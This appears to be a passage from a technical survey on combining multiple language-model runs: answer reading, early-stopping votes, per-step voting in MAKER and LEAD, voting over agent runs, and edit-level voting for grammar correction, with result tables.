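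Stronger models can read their own runs without special training. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had each model solve a problem eight or 16 times, shortened and shuffled the solutions, and asked a model to write a final answer. They told the model to judge the reasoning instead of following the majority, and to solve the problem from scratch if every solution looked wrong. The table shows results for eight runs on BeyondAIME, a harder set of contest problems.

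| Model | One run | Vote | After reading | Right in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.8% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 67.3% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.3% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 57.0% |
| GLM 4.6 | 74.1% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% |
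| Claude 4.5 | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% |

Reading beat voting for six of the eight models, but nearly all of the average gain came from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For those two, voting was no better than a single run, so much of what the reading model recovered must have come from answers that lost the vote.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this recovery on 10,000 questions with a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Of the roughly 1,900 questions that fewer than half of its 16 runs got right, the reading step corrected more than 500 and left about 1,400 wrong. It got wrong only about 30 of the questions that most runs got right. A vote would also have gotten some of the 500 right, because a correct answer can win with less than half of the runs.

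They also argue that a model can write a correct answer that none of its runs contained. To test this, they had the model write four final answers and compared the chance that at least one was right with the same chance for the original runs. They say the final answers did better in nearly half of their trials. But in their main table of mathematics and science results, the final answers did better only once, for GPT-OSS-20B on one contest, and many of the other results are ties. On a separate set of olympiad problems, the final answers did better for two of five models, by about 3 points each. Producing a correct answer that was missing from the runs therefore seems possible but uncommon.

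The model that reads the solutions doesn't need to be good at solving the problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores only 12.8% on AIME 2025 on its own, yet when it wrote the final answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's runs, it beat the average accuracy of those runs. The form of the input seems to matter more. Wen and colleagues' untrained 7B model, also a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, got worse when it read its own solutions in full. They blame the way such models keep track of positions in very long texts. HeavySkill shortens the solutions first, which probably explains much of the difference.

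Having a model read the runs requires an extra pass over a long input, which can't begin until the runs finish. Yang and colleagues compared this method with voting on 292 sets of three answers to mathematics problems. A model that read the three answers and chose one was right on 186 sets, while a vote was right on 182 and cost 12% to 21% less. The reading model had little room to do better, since it had only three answers to choose from and couldn't write a new one.

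### Votes that settle before the runs end

Runs of a reasoning model vary widely in length. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, 64 runs on a contest problem averaged about 17,000 tokens, but the longest took about 32,000, and an ordinary vote can't be counted until that run finishes.

To see how a vote develops, Zheng and colleagues interrupted each run every 500 tokens and made the model answer from its reasoning so far. On average, the answer that eventually won first took the lead at 31% of the length of the longest run. It was not yet safe to stop at that point, because early leads often changed.

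Parallel-Probe uses these interim answers to save computation. It lets all runs continue through a warm-up period, then stops them all once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row. It also ends any run that has disagreed with the leading answer for a set number of consecutive checks. The table compares it with a full vote over 64 runs, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

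| Model | Full vote | Parallel-Probe | Tokens saved | Reduction in longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.8% | 23.3% | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0% | 45.1% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.8% | 66.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 68.5% | 25% | 32% |

Adaptive-Consistency, which starts runs one at a time and stops when one answer is clearly ahead, saved more tokens. The savings were 28% for the smallest model and 48% to 67% for the others. But it took 11 to 22 times as long as the full vote, so Parallel-Probe is the better choice when someone is waiting for the answer.

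Removing the warm-up period lowered the smallest model's average accuracy on the two AIME exams from 25.8% to 23.5%. Ending the runs that disagree with the majority has a drawback if a model will read the runs afterwards, since one of the ended runs may have the right answer when the majority is wrong.

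## Can voting be used for long tasks, agents and free-form answers?

Voting can let a model complete a very long task without a mistake if the task divides into small steps and a program takes a vote on each one. Agents choose their own steps, and voting on their final answers has helped much less. For programs, essays and other free-form output, someone first has to decide what counts as the same answer.

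### How errors build up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

Small gains per step therefore matter a great deal on long tasks. A model with p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with p = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues give the general formula, in which a model has probability s of completing ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

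Their own models did worse than this, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. On their running-total task, which adds one number per turn, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but its chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake was below 50%. Earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models didn't have this problem, and removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it for the others.

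A vote can cover the whole task or each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, with errors that vary from run to run. A whole run then succeeds 54% of the time. A vote over three whole runs succeeds 57% of the time if all wrong runs give the same answer, and 68% if no two do. A vote of three on each step is right 99.7% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. Both methods use 60 step attempts in total.

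### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used votes on single steps to get a language model through more than a million moves of a puzzle without a mistake. In Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

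1. Give the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and ask for one move and the position that results.
2. Discard the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format.
3. Otherwise, count the move and the new position together as one vote.
4. Repeat until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. Start the next step from the winning position.

If the right answer has probability p and all errors produce the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

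1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead. Changing every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the vote ends with the right answer.

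The table works this out for 20 disks and a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Lead required (k) | Average runs per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four therefore takes about 4.3 million runs in total. An ordinary nine-run vote that stops once one answer has five votes is about as reliable, but it takes about 5.05 runs per step. At this accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer, so one more run per step is enough for a task 99 times as long.

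Asking for several moves in one call would undo much of this, because a vote is correct only if the whole sequence is right. With m moves per call and the same lead, the task costs 1/p^(m − 1) times as much. If each move is right 99% of the time, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### What the million-step run took

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often each model got a move wrong on a sample of steps. From this they calculated the vote lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect result, and the likely cost. The table gives some of the estimates from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

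| Model | Moves wrong | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

The most accurate model was not the cheapest to use. GPT-OSS-20B made 20 times as many mistakes as o3-mini, but its tokens were so cheap that requiring twice the lead still cost less than a fifth as much. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting GPT-OSS-20B. They used temperature 0 for the first run of each step and 0.1 for the rest, and required a lead of three votes. By the formula, this setup had about a 99% chance of finishing without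 a mistake, and it did.

The length limit was 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it mattered more for steps that the model got wrong repeatedly. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole task. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and stricter checks reduced it.

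One step needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some runs read one list from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these runs wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The program counted these as different answers, so the wrong votes split. When Meyerson and colleagues later ran the step more times, the right answer's lead kept growing.

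### When voting on steps fails

MAKER needs a task that someone has already divided into steps. For Towers of Hanoi, the prompt contained the whole strategy, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same without error. They used the puzzle to measure reliability rather than ability. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan.

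The votes on one step can run in parallel, but each step has to wait for the previous one unless its starting position is known beforehand. At five seconds per step, a million steps run in order would take about two months.

The most demanding condition is that the right answer is more common than any single wrong one at every step. The formula uses one value of p for all steps, but a single bad step is enough to ruin the result. If the model gets one step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers that to less than 2%.

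Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It starts with a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones, separated by an empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colours. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They put the strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call, and compared a single run per step with the lead-of-three rule. The last column gives results for their own method. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

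| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One run per step | Lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-5.2 with voting completed a task of 288 moves but failed one of 255. Most steps had an error rate close to zero, but a few had rates above one half, and on those the model kept giving the same wrong answer. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

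This version of the rule left out MAKER's checks on replies. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear whether such checks could catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, but their own examples suggest that the checks often could. On the hardest steps, the usual mistake was to omit or add a checker in a long row of identical ones, which produced a board of the wrong length. MAKER's program rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and a program that counted checkers would similarly reject these boards. The results therefore show that the lead-by-k rule can fail when used without these checks, but they don't test the full system.

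LEAD first runs each step as many times as there are checkers of each colour, and accepts the answer if all the runs agree. If they don't, it has the model write eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the move already made, then votes on the disputed move until one answer leads by three votes. This works because a move can be hard when it comes first in a reply but easy when it comes later. On the hardest step with 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 was right in 50% of sequences that began at that step, 74% that began one step earlier and all that began two steps earlier.

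The method used about 7 million tokens per attempt with o4-mini and 13 checkers per colour, compared with 1.5 million for the lead-of-three rule. It also depends on the runs disagreeing. With 17 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2's first 17 runs agreed on a wrong answer so often that LEAD would almost never have finished the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first runs to 70.

### Voting over whole agent runs

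Two runs of an agent may have no steps in common to vote on, so the simple alternative is to vote on their final answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested this on 200 questions from HotpotQA, each with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its answer. Four models ran ten times on each question at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The paper estimated the accuracy of a three-run vote by repeatedly drawing three of the ten stored runs.

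| Model | One run | Vote of 3 | Vote of 10 | Accuracy when all 3 agree | Questions on which all 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The paper contrasts these small gains with the 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues found for self-consistency, mostly on arithmetic, and attributes the difference to the agents' early wrong actions. But the type of question may matter as much as the use of an agent. Loo's test used no agent, and combining 20 runs still added only 0.4 points on HotpotQA.

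The differences between models fit the paper's explanation better. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% of Llama's. Llama varied its actions more between runs and gained the most from voting.

Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only 1.2 points for Gemini. These gains aren't comparable with those from voting, because the agent leaves many questions unanswered. A single run of GPT-5 gets 79.6% of questions right and 20.4% wrong. With the agreement rule, it gets 48.6% right and 6.6% wrong, and leaves 44.8% unanswered. A single run would have been right on about 69% of those unanswered questions.

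The rule therefore gives up 31 right answers to avoid about 14 wrong ones. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm, the rule is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It can also be worthwhile if a person or a stronger model takes over the unanswered questions. Requiring five runs to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2%, but it then answered only 48.1% of the questions.

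Agreement between runs gives little protection against wrong answers on the hardest questions. On 36 questions, the four models' runs were right less than 40% of the time on average. In 61 cases, a model's runs on one of these questions followed at most two different sequences of actions, and the most common answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were actually correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

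For Gemini, agreement between runs on the sequence of actions was a better sign of a correct answer than agreement on the answer itself. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time on the 122 questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences, and 41.2% of the time on the 66 where they followed four or more. Comparing the sequences takes no extra runs, though three runs would give a rougher measure of agreement than ten.

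Agreement between agents seems to be a useful predictor of whether the final answer will be right only when it is measured over whole runs. It then scored 0.65 to 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. On the same questions, agreement on the second action scored 0.49 to 0.60, and asking a model how confident it was scored 0.48 to 0.55.

The runs also must not change anything outside themselves. These agents meet that condition because they only read a fixed set of texts. If an agent edits a shared database, the second run starts from what the first one changed, so the runs are no longer independent. If an agent books flights, each run makes its own booking before the vote.

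### Counting answers that never match exactly

Correct programs and good summaries rarely match word for word, so the vote has to count something else.

For code, voting can count the programs' outputs. Suppose five runs each write a program to find the median of a list, and the voting program runs all five on the lists [3, 1, 2] and [4, 1, 3, 2].

| Programs | Result for 3, 1, 2 | Result for 4, 1, 3, 2 |
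|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 3 |

A and B form the largest group, so the vote returns either of them, and both are right. The vote doesn't require knowing the correct results in advance, but it does depend on the choice of inputs. With the first list alone, A, B, C and D would form one group, and the vote could return a program that fails on every list of even length. Meyerson and colleagues note that leading coding systems often vote on the outputs of complete programs in this way.

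A program can group short text answers by meaning, usually by asking a language model whether two answers are equivalent, so that "Pasek and Paul" and "Pasek & Paul" would count as the same answer. In earlier work on "semantic density", Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the meaning a model expresses most consistently across runs is more likely to be right than its greedy answer. But grouping by meaning is less clear-cut than matching numbers. "A few days" may match "about a week", which may match "ten days", although "a few days" doesn't match "ten days".

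A third option is to show the candidates to further runs and let those runs vote. Meyerson and colleagues tried this in a more general version of MAKER, in which the model also decides how to divide the task. Some runs proposed ways to split a problem in two, and others voted for one of them. With GPT-4.1 mini, larger votes raised the success rate to 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and to 95% for six-digit numbers. Multiplication answers are easy to check, so the result doesn't show how well this would work for essays.

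### Voting on parts of a text

When the output is a revised version of the input, the vote can be on each change separately. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, used this to stop language models from rewriting sentences that only needed a small correction. Their method has four steps:

1. Have one model correct the sentence eight times.
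2. Compare each version with the original and list the edits, such as "start" to "starts".
3. Count how many of the eight versions contain each edit.
4. Apply to the original only the edits that reach a set number of votes.

The result can be a sentence that no run wrote. In one example, a student wrote "when the semester start". With a threshold of two votes, the output corrected the verb but also changed "travelling" to the American spelling and "beach" to "the beaches". With a threshold of seven, only the verb correction remained.

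A low threshold can combine edits that don't belong together. If four runs change "the child play" to "the children play" and four change it to "the child plays", a threshold of three accepts both edits and produces "the children plays". A threshold of more than half the runs prevents this for any two edits, because at least one run must have made both.

Goto and colleagues compared edit voting with greedy decoding and with picking the whole version most similar to the other seven. The scores below combine precision (the share of the model's edits that are right) and recall (the share of the necessary edits that it makes), with more weight on precision. The last column shows the threshold that worked best on separate development data.

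| Test and model | Greedy | Most similar version | Edit voting | Votes needed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 22.8 | 36.9 | 8 |
| CWEB-G, Gemma-2-9B | 33.0 | 33.1 | 42.7 | 8 |
| CWEB-G, Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 39.1 | 42.9 | 8 |
| BEA-2019, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 6 |
| BEA-2019, Gemma-2-9B | 59.5 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 8 |
| BEA-2019, Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 7 |

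Picking the most similar version helped little on CWEB-G, a set of texts with few errors. If all eight versions contain some unnecessary change, whichever one is picked will contain one too. Voting on each change separately could remove them, since the unnecessary changes may differ between versions and so fail to get enough votes.

The best threshold on CWEB-G was unanimity, so the method changes a passage only when every run proposes the same change. This is much like the agents that answer only when all runs agree, and it has a similar drawback. Llama's precision rose from 19.8% to 37.9%, but its recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%, so it missed far more of the real errors.

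That trade works poorly for texts that need a lot of correction. On a German test set with many errors per sentence, edit voting lowered the scores of all three models by 0.7 to 6.8 points. On a Romanian set, Qwen3-8B fell from 78.2 to 63.5 on a different measure. Czech was an exception, since scores rose by 4 to 11 points even though its texts also needed many corrections. Some of the improvement elsewhere came from removing irrelevant text that a model had added after the corrected sentence, and simpler filters might also do this.

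Four runs were enough for most of the gain on BEA-2019, and eight were enough on CWEB-G. But GECToR, a system with 0.4 billion weights trained for correction, did better in a single pass than any of the three general models did with eight runs, scoring 46.9 on CWEB-G and 73.9 on BEA-2019.
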